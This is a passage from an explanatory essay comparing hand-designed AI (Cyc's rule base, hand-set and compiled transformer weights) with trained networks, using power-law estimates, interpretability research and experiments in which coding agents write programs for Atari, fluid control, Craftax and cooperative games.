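share of cases not covered = n^(−α) / (α × ζ(1+α))

Here ζ(1+α) is the sum of 1/k^(1+α) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss of six language models fell with model size as a power law, with α of about 0.083. For that value, the formula is roughly 0.95 × n^(−0.083).

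If we treat each hand-written rule as one of these pieces, we can estimate how much a rule base would achieve. The last column uses α = 0.4, the value from an artificial task discussed below.

| Number of rules | Cases covered if α = 0.083 | Cases covered if α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46% | 94.9% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 98.0% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 99.2% |
| 1 million | 70% | 99.7% |
| 10 million | 75% | 99.9% |
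| 100 million | 79% | 99.95% |

With α = 0.083, the first thousand rules cover nearly half of all cases, while the 90 million added in the last row cover about four more in every hundred. Halving the share of uncovered cases takes about 4,200 times as many rules at this α, but fewer than six times as many with α = 0.4. So even if rules were equally easy to write in two subjects, hand design could be practical in one and hopeless in the other.

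The same curve casts doubt on the 1985 forecast for Cyc. If each article draws at random on the same number of pieces of common sense, with α = 0.083, the number of new entries per article would fall only by about half over the first 3,000 articles. Lenat and colleagues had expected it to fall several hundredfold, from dozens to 0.1. They allowed that this forecast might fail, and wrote that such a failure would be "an interesting finding about common sense".

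Nobody has measured α for common-sense rules, so these numbers are only an illustration. The value of 0.083 comes from predicting internet text, and the largest of the seven models that Michaud and colleagues tested didn't fit the trend. They also found that predicting most words seems to draw on several pieces of knowledge at once, which could make a rule base perform worse than the table shows. For example, the argument about the smiling parent needs six rules. If the program had a 70% chance of having each rule, it would have all six only 12% of the time.

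A good generalisation can replace many hand-written facts. The 10,000 most common kinds of living thing form about 100 million pairs, counting each order separately, and a program might need to know for each pair whether something can be both. Cyc's staff covered nearly all of them with the standard biological classification and one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other. Lenat and Marcus say generalisations like this reduced the work from a trillion hours to a few million.

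The mechanism is clearer in the artificial task, where Michaud and colleagues combined 500 parity problems of the kind discussed earlier, each on three of 100 bits, and made some far more common than others. Networks learned the problems roughly in order of frequency. They learned each one suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly because the jumps happened at different times. A designer who knew the task could easily have solved the rare problems too, since elimination solves a parity problem from slightly more than 100 examples.

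### The same curve at different prices

The power law also applies to trained networks. One explanation for the decline of hand-built AI is that both methods follow this same curve but differ in how much the effort costs. Reaching a given level of performance takes a certain amount of work, which either people or machines can do. In the 1980s computation was so expensive that it made sense for people to do most of the work. As computation got cheaper, it made sense to give more of the work to machines.

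Cyc's figures fit this explanation quite well. A person-year on the project cost about $100,000 by both available estimates. If the price of computation halved every two years, it fell by a factor of about a million over the same four decades.

With α = 0.083, the millionth most useful piece of knowledge matters in about one case in 40 million. If a network needs 100 examples to learn it, the network has to process about four billion cases. A person could write it as a rule in about ten minutes at Cyc's average rate, without waiting for any examples. But the network also learns a great many other things from those four billion cases. The models that Michaud and colleagues tested had trained on about 300 billion words and parts of words.

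Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the most effective methods over 70 years were, by a large margin, general ones that make use of more computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay the same, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available in only slightly more time than a typical project takes. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found that the field had strongly followed Sutton's principles. The study shows what researchers chose to work on, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of results.

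### Counting the human design in trained networks

A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that the networks that won at image recognition contain a good deal of human design. They are convolutional networks, which people designed to apply the same small filter at every position in a picture because a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left.

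This greatly reduces the number of weights. Suppose one layer of the cat recogniser turns the 10,000 pixels into another 10,000 values. If every pixel feeds every value, the layer has 100 million weights, whereas a single 3-by-3 filter has nine. Brooks thought that making a network learn this for itself would increase the cost of training by many orders of magnitude.

Brooks also pointed out that when people stop writing rules, they have other work to do instead, such as labelling the pictures, choosing the network's structure and deciding how to train it. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign caused one network to read it as a 45 mph speed limit. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red whatever the light. To give a network this knowledge, a designer could add a stage that corrects for the colour of the light, or pay for a large set of labelled pictures that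 teach the same thing. Brooks counted both as building in knowledge, and argued that a fair comparison has to use the total cost, including electricity.

Brooks is right to count the human work of labelling, but that work doesn't explain why the neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest, because the hand-designed entries used the same labelled pictures. Language models need far fewer labels because they learn by predicting the next word, which the text already contains.

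Later work also weakened the example of the convolutional network. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge of position. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but better when first trained on 300 million. The knowledge built into convolutional networks was a very good substitute for data when data was scarce.

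The human design that remains in networks consists of a few choices that always matter. Applying one filter everywhere in an image is a single decision that helps with every picture, so it belongs at the top of the power-law ranking. Cyc's rules about heads and barns are much further down, and supplying millions of rules that rarely matter takes people far more work. A reader commenting on Brooks's post expected the best systems always to combine design with learning, with designers building in the constraints they know how to express and training examples supplying the others.

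### Expensive labour or missing knowledge

Cyc gives some support to the view that hand design would work as well as training if someone paid for enough of it. Its staff wrote about 10,000 rules per person-year up to 1995 and, using Liu's total of 30 million, about 15,000 per person-year after that. The two counts may cover slightly different kinds of entry, but there is no sign that rules became harder to write as the collection grew. The labor needed rose roughly in proportion to the number of rules, rather than showing the exponential growth described earlier.

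More money couldn't easily speed up the work, however. Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp tried larger teams, total output usually fell, because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting grew longer. A project that needs 2,000 person-years and can't use more than about 50 people will take about 40 years on any budget. This limit arises because people have to agree on a shared set of concepts, and it isn't obviously inherent in explicit rules.

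The vision results are harder to explain by the cost of programmers. Researchers at many universities and companies were competing to improve hand-designed features, and they had millions of labelled pictures to test them on, but they didn't know what features to write beyond edges. Cheaper programmers would have had the same problem unless they could also discover the features, by trial and error or by studying a trained network. People writing programs to play Go had faced a similar problem. Lenat and colleagues left visual knowledge out of their 1985 plan, and Lenat and Marcus doubted that even English could express what a cat looks like.

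The evidence on common sense is inconclusive. People can state common-sense facts, such as that animals have heads, whereas vision researchers couldn't state the knowledge they needed. But Cyc has no published results on standard benchmarks, and its staff had nothing like Fishtest to measure whether a new rule improved the system. They checked by hand whether each rule was generally true, which doesn't show whether it was useful. We know roughly what the first million rules and the next 29 million each cost, but not how much they improved Cyc's performance at anything.

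## Features written by hand into network weights

Hand-designed vision systems got stuck because nobody knew which combinations of edges to compute next. Researchers can look for these combinations in a trained network, then write similar weights by hand.

### Curve detectors

According to *Curve Detectors*, curves are a good test of whether a network's units mean anything to people. Curve detectors are only slightly more complex than the edge detectors that most researchers already accepted, and a computer can easily draw artificial curves.

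In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced how InceptionV1, an image network from Google, builds its curve detectors from line and edge detectors in earlier layers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call such a group of features, together with the weights that connect them, a circuit.

A much simplified arch detector could take input from line detectors at three places. On the left it adds 1 for a line that slopes up and subtracts 1 for one that slopes down. On the right it does the reverse, and in the middle it adds 1 for a flat line.

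| Shape | Left | Middle | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| Straight flat line | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cup | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

If the unit subtracts 2 and passes on only positive results, it responds to the arch but not to the other two. Rotating the pattern of weights produces detectors for curves facing other directions.

Once they understood the learned circuit, Cammarata and colleagues wrote the weights of a new network by hand using the same ideas. They measured how units in both networks responded to artificial curves. The hand-written detectors approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

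The test used clean, computer-drawn curves, while photographs also contain fur, shadows and clutter, so InceptionV1 might not recognise objects equally well with the hand-written detectors in place. But the good match on drawn curves shows that people can write a feature beyond edges, at least approximately, after seeing how a network does it.

### Addition on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered a complete algorithm from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer's attention layers let each position in a sequence of symbols collect information from other positions, and ordinary hidden units then process the result.

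The task was addition that wraps around at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained the network on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly memorised those, but took around 10,000 passes through them before it could also add the other pairs correctly.

A programmer would write this task in one line. The network had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°, 9 + 5 works like this:

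9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°

cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° × cos 150° − sin 270° × sin 150° = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = sin 270° × cos 150° + cos 270° × sin 150° = 0.87

The network has to give every possible answer a score. For an answer at angle c, the score is:

0.5 × cos c + 0.87 × sin c

The answer 2 is at 60° and scores 1, the highest possible. Its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

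With 113 positions on the circle, neighbouring answers are much harder to separate, because an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network solved this by using five circles. Counting from 0 to 113 goes round the first circle 14 times, and round the others 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, an answer that is off by one scores about −2, and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

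Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by replacing the network's output scores with the formula, using one fitted coefficient for each circle. The loss on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula did slightly better than the network. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

The researchers could recognise the pattern because they already knew some trigonometry. Modular multiplication shows how much such knowledge matters. Earlier work had found that networks used every frequency for multiplication, which suggested a less readable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the earlier work had looked for the wrong frequencies. Only a few of the frequencies suited to multiplication matter, and the network converts multiplication into addition.

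Writing each number as a power turns multiplication into addition. If numbers wrap around at 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents. This gives 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7.

So weights that look like a mess may have a short description in terms that the person studying them hasn't tried yet. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to find readable equivalents of larger networks, although nobody knows which terms would describe how a network recognises cats. There may also be several mechanisms to find for a single task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which networks learned to add in different ways depending on their training settings.

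### Ten-digit sums with ten weights

People already know how to add, so they don't need to study a trained network before writing addition into a network's weights by hand. In 2026 the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos ran an open contest to build the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers. Entries had to get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. They also had to produce the answer one digit at a time, using general-purpose code that would work for other tasks with other weights, so that entrants couldn't hide the arithmetic in the code around the network.

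Entrants could train the weights or set them by hand. The standings from April 2026 were:

| Entry | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, first attempt by Claude Code | 6,080 | 100% |
| Trained, first attempt by Codex | 1,644 | 99.04% |
| Smallest trained | 62 | 100% |
| Smallest set by hand | 10 | 100% |

A hand-set adder has to line up the digits, add each pair and deal with carries. Take the hundreds digit of 4,758 + 3,467. The digits to its right are 58 and 67, which add up to s = 125. There is a carry if s is at least 100, and two hidden units can test for this:

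carry = max(0, s − 99) − max(0, s − 100) = 26 − 25 = 1

The hundreds digit is then the last digit of 7 + 4 + 1 = 12, which is 2. If s were 80, both terms would be 0 and there would be no carry. Some of the hand-set entries use a pair of units like this. One entry with 36 weights also uses a fixed formula that changes attention strength by a factor of ten from one digit to the next, so attention supplies the place values.

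The designer had to specify more than the count of ten weights suggests. A number used in several places counts once, and fixed position formulas don't count at all, so part of the solution is in the structure of the network. But the trained entries used similar tricks under the same counting rules and still needed six times as many weights.

Papailiopoulos argues that networks with hand-set weights can be smaller because training doesn't have to be able to find those weights. Several entrants noticed that the accuracy of trained networks changed sharply at around 800 weights. Better designs and training methods later brought trained networks down to 62 weights, so the early limit came from how people were training them. The best trained entry may still be some way above the true minimum.

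The contest measured size, so its results don't show which approach took less time. Hand-setting also wasn't always human work, since seven of the 21 hand-set entries credited AI tools such as Codex or Claude Code.

### Compiling programs into weights

A designer who doesn't want to work out each weight can write a program and have a compiler convert it. RASP, a small programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, has operations that match the parts of a transformer. "Select" chooses which positions to read, "aggregate" averages what is there, and other operations work on each position separately. A crude RASP program for detecting a list inside another list could be:

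1. Select every position so far.
2. Average a value that is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else.
3. Answer "nested" if the average is above 0.2.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), Tracr keeps a program's variables in separate directions inside the network so that they don't interfere. The paper also describes 121 RASP programs that GPT-4 wrote. Networks compiled from programs like these are useful for testing interpretability methods because researchers already know how these networks work.

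*The New Compiler Stack* (2026) reports that the programs researchers can compile are still quite limited in size and in the variety of their operations. Sah points out in *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) that Tracr builds small networks from scratch that can't use ordinary language, and that its method relies on design features that current language models have dropped.

Sah wrote a compiler that adds arithmetic circuits to existing language models. These models rescale their internal values at every layer, by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold, so Sah stores a reference value next to each number. If 7 and its reference of 1 become 0.7 and 0.1, their ratio is still 7, which the circuit is built to recover. The model's existing channels were all in use, so Sah widened the network and put the circuit in the new channels.

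With the added circuit, a model from IBM scored 99.17% on six-digit arithmetic and one from Alibaba scored 100%. The same models scored only 42.2% and 61.7% when they were fine-tuned on 12,800 examples instead. Sah's circuits needed no training examples, but they had between 1 million and 2.5 million non-zero weights, far more than the tiny adders in the contest. Unlike those adders, they also had to subtract, multiply and work inside a model built for something else. The models' ability to use language still came entirely from training.

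AI systems can now also edit weights directly. In *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, Franzen (2026) describes an experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra changed about 0.016% of the weights in a small Qwen model. The Qwen model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Most of this gain seems to have come from fixing a fault. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the original model repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems, and that the edit cut this to 33.1%. Turning off the model's long reasoning mode, without any edit, gave scores of 44–52%. On a Google model that rarely got stuck this way, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Finding and repairing the fault was impressive, but Astra added little new mathematical ability to the weights.

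People can evidently write the weights for small parts of a network by hand once they know what those parts should compute. They already knew this for arithmetic, but had to learn it for curves by studying a trained network. For most of what a language model does, trained networks are the only worked examples to copy. How much people can write by hand therefore depends largely on how well they can read trained networks.

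### Training networks to be readable

One way to make a network easier to read is to train it with far fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

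One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit that does this has only nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. A programmer could have written this circuit in RASP.

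Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two, and works much like the crude bracket program above. It averages a signal for opening brackets over everything so far, then applies a threshold. The same number of brackets therefore gives a weaker signal in a longer list. Two opening brackets among eight symbols give 0.25, which is above a threshold of 0.2, but among 20 symbols they give only 0.1. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause the model to make mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models do something similar.

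Understanding each circuit took roughly one researcher-day. The team studied only three this way and picked them because they looked simple, so a typical circuit would probably take longer. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights in sparse models could be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

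Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of comparable ability. If the ordinary model took a week to train, the sparse one would take about two to 19 years on the same hardware. Each use of the model would also require that much more computation, which matters a great deal for a popular chatbot.

Gao and colleagues see considerable room to make sparse models more efficient, for example with software designed for sparse calculations, but they think these models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The 100 to 1,000 range comes from small models, so it may not hold for large ones. It also isn't an estimate for hand design, because gradient descent found all the features.

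### How far reverse-engineering has got

Researchers would also like to read ordinary models without having to train sparse ones. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reverses what Tracr does by turning a trained transformer into a program. For a network with one layer and one attention head, the full translation has 13 lines and adds up five terms to make a prediction. After the researchers removed everything unnecessary, the only term left depended on the symbols that attention had collected. Large models have many layers and thousands of attention heads, so their programs would be much longer.

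Two leading groups have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, but over the past year has shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers urgently need ways to inspect what happens inside them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Its co-author Neel Nanda had led the work on modular addition.

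Nick Cammarata, lead author on the curve detector work, is much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. When the team first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret.

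Cammarata also gives rough figures for Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights. Its units can respond positively or negatively, and Cammarata counts each direction separately. About 90% of these directions have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one function and how many weak responses are included. For example, one unit responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that units can be described concisely and that their behaviour is predictable.

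If these results hold up, they are a big improvement on the situation Amodei described, in which most units respond to a mix of unrelated things. But to read the network as a program, a reader also needs to know how the units affect one another.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why weights can be misleading even when every feature is clear. Features share a limited number of channels, so two that never occur together may still appear to be strongly connected. For example, mentions of the *Titanic* might appear to affect the choice of a closing bracket only because the two features share channels. Copying every connection into a hand-written program would include many useless ones, so the programmer would first have to work out which connections matter.

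## Programs written by AI agents compared with trained networks

Coding agents can also write ordinary programs instead of changing weights. In early 2026, people on a web forum discussed whether enormous numbers of superintelligent programmers could make good old-fashioned AI work. A former robotics developer doubted it and challenged the others to write a function that counts the palm trees in a 4K photograph, which a computer stores as about 25 million numbers. The developer argued that any such function would itself be a giant table of numbers with some complications added. A large enough team might, with enormous effort, hard-code the knowledge for a chatbot, but anyone could defeat it by putting it in a situation its programmers hadn't foreseen.

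One participant pointed to problems where little data is available. Newton's laws fit in a few lines of code and can predict the positions of the planets from far fewer examples than the 10,000 a network might be trained on. A robot in an unfamiliar workplace also has few examples to learn from. Another participant asked what would make the palm-tree function impossible to write. Fuzzy categories don't seem to make it impossible, because explicit mathematics can handle probabilities. Perhaps each mechanism affects so many inputs that nobody could edit one without breaking others. Or perhaps people could write the function, but doing so would always take at least as many resources as training it.

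Several groups have now had coding agents write programs for games, fluid simulations and medical images, and have measured the results.

### The edit-and-test loop

Weng (2026) began the experiments in *Learning Beyond Gradients* while looking for a way to check that the games in EnvPool, a collection of game simulators Weng maintains, behaved correctly. Running a neural network for every check took too much computation, so Weng asked Codex, using the model GPT-5.4, to write a strategy for the Atari game Breakout.

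The first result was mediocre. The low score also gave little guidance, since the program might have misread the screen, confused the controls or simply played badly. Weng then asked the agent to keep working through a cycle:

1. Try the available actions and see what changes.
2. Write code that locates the important objects.
3. Write a policy, meaning the rules that choose each action.
4. Play complete games and record the scores and videos.
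5. Study the failures and edit the policy.
6. Simplify the code and check that it still plays as well.

Weng calls this process heuristic learning. As in reinforcement learning, the system improves by trial and error, but the agent edits code instead of training a network, and a single edit can replace the whole strategy.

Weng thinks earlier rule-based systems failed mainly because they took people too much work to maintain. A rule added to fix one case would break another, and after enough patches nobody dared to delete anything. An agent can reread the code and repeat all the old tests after every edit. Atari games provide a kind of test that Cyc, one of those earlier systems, lacked.

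### From 387 to 864 in Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Clearing two walls gives the maximum score of 864. The agent first found the ball, paddle and bricks by their colours. It then compared their positions with the console's 128 bytes of memory to work out which bytes stored them.

The policy predicts where the ball will land. Suppose the ball is 60 pixels above the paddle, falling 4 pixels per step and moving right 3 pixels per step. It will land in 15 steps, after travelling 45 pixels sideways. If the right-hand wall is 30 pixels away, the ball will bounce and come back 15 pixels, so the paddle should wait 15 pixels to the right of the ball's present position.

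With this rule the program scored 387. Three further changes took it to the maximum:

| New score | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 507 | The ball settled into a loop that hit no bricks | After 1,024 steps without a point, aim 12 or 6 pixels to one side |
| 839 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | Lead these balls by three steps instead of six |
| 864 | The sideways aim made the paddle miss late in the game | Reduce the offset as the ball approaches, and correct for a short delay in the paddle's movement |

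The last change reduces the offset over the final eight steps. With four steps to go, a 12-pixel offset shrinks to 6.

A programmer looking at the score of 387 could easily have kept trying to make the returns more accurate, though they were already accurate. The agent found the real fault by watching the video and checking the last few dozen steps, which contain much more information than the score.

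The finished program scored 864 in all three test games. The agent then replaced the memory readings with code that used only the screen, and this version reached 864 after another 14,504 steps in the game. Weng warns against treating 14,504 as the number of steps needed to learn Breakout from images, because the agent had already worked out the strategy.

### Fifty-seven Atari games

Weng then repeated the process on a standard set of 57 Atari games. For each game, three agents worked from the screen and three from the console's memory, for a total of 342 runs. Nobody helped the agents during the runs, and they weren't allowed to train a network or read the games' source code.

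Weng compared the results with two implementations of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. The table gives the median score over the games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. A step is one action in the game.

| Steps | Code using the screen | Code using memory | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 0.32 | 0.26 | Clearly lower |
| About 10 million | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.88 and 0.92 |

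The programs were well ahead of PPO after a million steps and slightly behind it after ten million. A network starting from random weights has to learn to detect the ball before it can learn to hit it, while the agent could write a ball detector almost immediately.

Using the better of the two input types for each game, the programs' final median is 0.83, between the two PPO results of 0.80 and 0.98. Using the best single run for each game raises the programs' median to 1.18, but this selects the luckiest of six attempts after the scores are known.

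Results also varied widely between games, which the medians do not show. The programs did relatively well on Asterix, Bowling, Centipede, Skiing and Tennis. PPO was much stronger on Atlantis, Video Pinball, Assault, Road Runner, Star Gunner and Up'n Down.

The agent's programs failed in a different way on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross rooms full of traps and collect keys, and points are rare. In an earlier attempt, the program got closer to the first key but never scored. One later run reached 400 points, but its program essentially replayed a fixed list of 86 moves without reacting to the screen, which works only if the game unfolds the same way every time. Weng concluded that such games need programs that can search, remember and recover from mistakes, which simple if-then rules do poorly.

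The comparison with PPO counts only steps in the game, not the computation the agent used to read logs, watch videos and write code. So the early lead shows that the agent needed less experience than PPO, but not which method used less computation.

Even the amount of experience used to develop a program can be hard to count. Weng's agent also wrote a controller for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and raised its score from about 2,300 to over 6,000 in roughly 100,000 steps, a result within the usual range for deep reinforcement learning. That count excludes the steps the controller simulates before each move, when it tries out many short sequences of actions in its own copy of the simulator. One version tried 48 sequences of eight steps, or 384 simulated steps for every step that Weng counted.

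### Controlling fluids with the same budget

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) reports a stricter comparison on 13 simulated tasks, including reducing the drag on a cylinder with jets, smoothing waves in a falling film of liquid, and calming convection in a heated fluid. These simulations are slow, which limits how many steps are practical to run.

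The coding agents had the same number of simulation steps as reinforcement learning. They could abandon a bad controller early, but the steps it had used still counted. They couldn't copy the simulator to look ahead, as the Ant controller did, or use any information that the trained policies lacked.

Garnier and colleagues compared the best written controller with the best trained one on each task. The written controller scored higher on eight tasks, matched the trained one on two and scored lower on three. In a turbulent channel, it reduced drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the trained controller.

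The channel controller is short. At each point on the walls it takes two velocity readings, u and v, and rescales them relative to the rest of the wall. It then calculates:

signal = 0.211 × u − 0.264 × v

It then averages each signal with its neighbours, subtracts the wall's mean and limits the result to a safe range. In tests, removing any step reduced the benefit, and removing the rescaling eliminated most of it.

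The controller for the falling film has sensors upstream of each jet. A wave takes time to travel from the sensors to the jet, so the controller waits 11 steps before it acts. One of the four things it measures is:

middle reading − ½ × (first reading + last reading)

This is the bend-finding filter described earlier, multiplied by −½. Nobody had told the agent to use a delay or to look for bends. When the researchers increased the number of jets from five to ten, the agent kept the same structure and changed a few constants, including the delay, which it shortened to eight steps. After about 500 more simulated episodes, the new controller beat the best trained policy.

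One of the losses was on the cylinder. The researchers ran that controller for 400 steps, five times the original time limit. It stayed stable, as did one of the trained policies, but the PPO policy lost control soon after the original limit.

More information didn't always help the agent. When Garnier and colleagues gave it measurements from the whole fluid around the cylinder instead of a limited set of sensors, its best score fell from −0.12 to −0.33, and the best trained policy scored about 0. The agent had many more possible features to consider, and most of the ones it tried failed later checks. A photograph has far more possible features still. However, the successful channel controller also read complete grids of measurements, so a large input isn't a problem when a simple rule works at every point.

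The results depended heavily on the agent. On the seven smaller tasks, the average normalised score was 1.13 for Codex with GPT-5.5, 0.98 for Claude Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Craftax and the choice of feedback

Craftax is a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and descends through eight increasingly difficult levels below the surface. Each game has a new map and can last 100,000 actions. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026) describes how Codex and Claude Code improved a single program for playing the game over 25 versions. The agents could read the game's source code, but the program received only what a player would see.

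Gallego tested every version on the same 2,048 new maps. The table shows the share of games that reached the last level and the running total of tokens (words or parts of words) the agents had written.

| Feedback given to the agents | Reached the last level | Output tokens so far |
|---|---|---|
| Results of whole games | 0.29% | 0.7 million |
| Success rate on each level | 10.45% | 2.8 million |
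| Results of continuing from saved games | 15.09% | 4.3 million |
| Results for separate goals, such as fetching food | 30.18% | 7.7 million |
| Checks on the program's estimates and shared parts | 50.49% | 11.8 million |

With feedback from whole games, the average score rose for four rounds and then did not improve over the next six. The program reached the last level on six of the 2,048 maps. A change that made it 50% more likely to get there would have raised that number to about nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

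Reaching the last level requires success on eight levels in a row. If the chance of success were the same on each level, an overall rate of 0.29% would correspond to 48% per level, and 50.49% to 92%. An improvement on one level is easy to detect when the agents measure that level separately. Similarly, in the earlier cat recogniser example, testing each part alone made the search manageable.

But the levels in Craftax affect one another. Suppose one way of completing a level succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the player so weak that the chance of finishing the game is only 20%, for an overall chance of 18%. A slower way that succeeds 80% of the time and leaves a 50% chance of finishing has an overall chance of 40%. In one round, the changes that most helped the program reach the next level tended to be worse for reaching the last one. Gallego therefore had the agents save games at important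 points, make a change, and play on to the end.

The saved games helped locate specific faults. About a third of the games that reached the seventh level, the Ice Realm, ended with the player dying on a trip back to an earlier level. Gallego's agents made these trips a separate goal and assigned an agent to it. The success rate on the Ice Realm then rose from 41% to 64%.

Since the agents also used more tokens in the later rounds, Gallego ran controls. One agent started from the version that had stopped improving, with the same budget as the first round of level-by-level feedback. Gallego told it only to reach the last level more often. Without prompting, it thought of measuring each level, but it reached the last level in only 1.46% of games, versus 4.74% in the main experiment. Another agent started with the more advanced feedback but no program. It wrote 737,000 tokens without ever reaching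 the last level, because it had no successful games to judge its changes by.

Each of these controls was run only once, and Gallego chose when to change the feedback, so a person contributed to the result. Gallego also gives no score for a trained network. The experiment shows that an agent can keep improving a long program if the feedback is good enough, but not whether training a network would have been faster.

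Another test bears on the forum argument that explicit programs can't cope with new situations. Agents separated the program's general skills from its strategy and wrote compilers that turn a new goal into a new strategy. One goal was to reach the first level, return to the surface, collect six pieces of coal, and then reach the second level with at least two pieces left. The agents used only goals with two to four stages to develop the compilers. On 48 new goals, the resulting programs succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 37% for the best fixed strategy. On goals with seven or eight stages, they succeeded 67% of the time. However, all the goals came from a fixed vocabulary within one game, so they were far less varied than what people might do to a chatbot.

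### Text games, teamwork and a programming contest

In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete programs for 16 single-player text games, including Blackjack and 2048. After an average of 89 rounds of revision, the programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 playing the games directly with a high level of reasoning. The programs scored higher in three games, GPT-5.2 scored higher in five, and they tied in the other eight. Lou and colleagues didn't attempt complete programs for two-player games, which they consider much harder because a program has to anticipate its opponent. The experiment compared the programs with general language models, not with networks trained for the games.

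*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares programs written by coding agents with trained networks on games where players must cooperate with partners they have never met. Reinforcement learning often does badly in these games because two networks trained together develop conventions that other partners don't share. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, networks scored 154 with the partner they had trained with and −55 with a partner from a separate training run. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 138 and 137 in the corresponding tests. With unfamiliar partners, coding agents did better than the trained methods in all six layouts and in every tested version of the card game Yokai.

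Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, was harder for the written programs. The best one scored 21.9, while trained networks playing with their own partners scored up to 24.5. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write explicit rules for drawing conclusions from a long history of play. But given a plain-English guide to the signals human players use, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that scored 20.3 with an outside bot that follows those signals. None of these trained networks scored above 5.6 with that bot. The researchers also trained a network while encouraging it to choose the same moves as the written program. This hybrid did best with outside bots. It scored 22.0 with the signal-following bot and 24.3 with its own partner.

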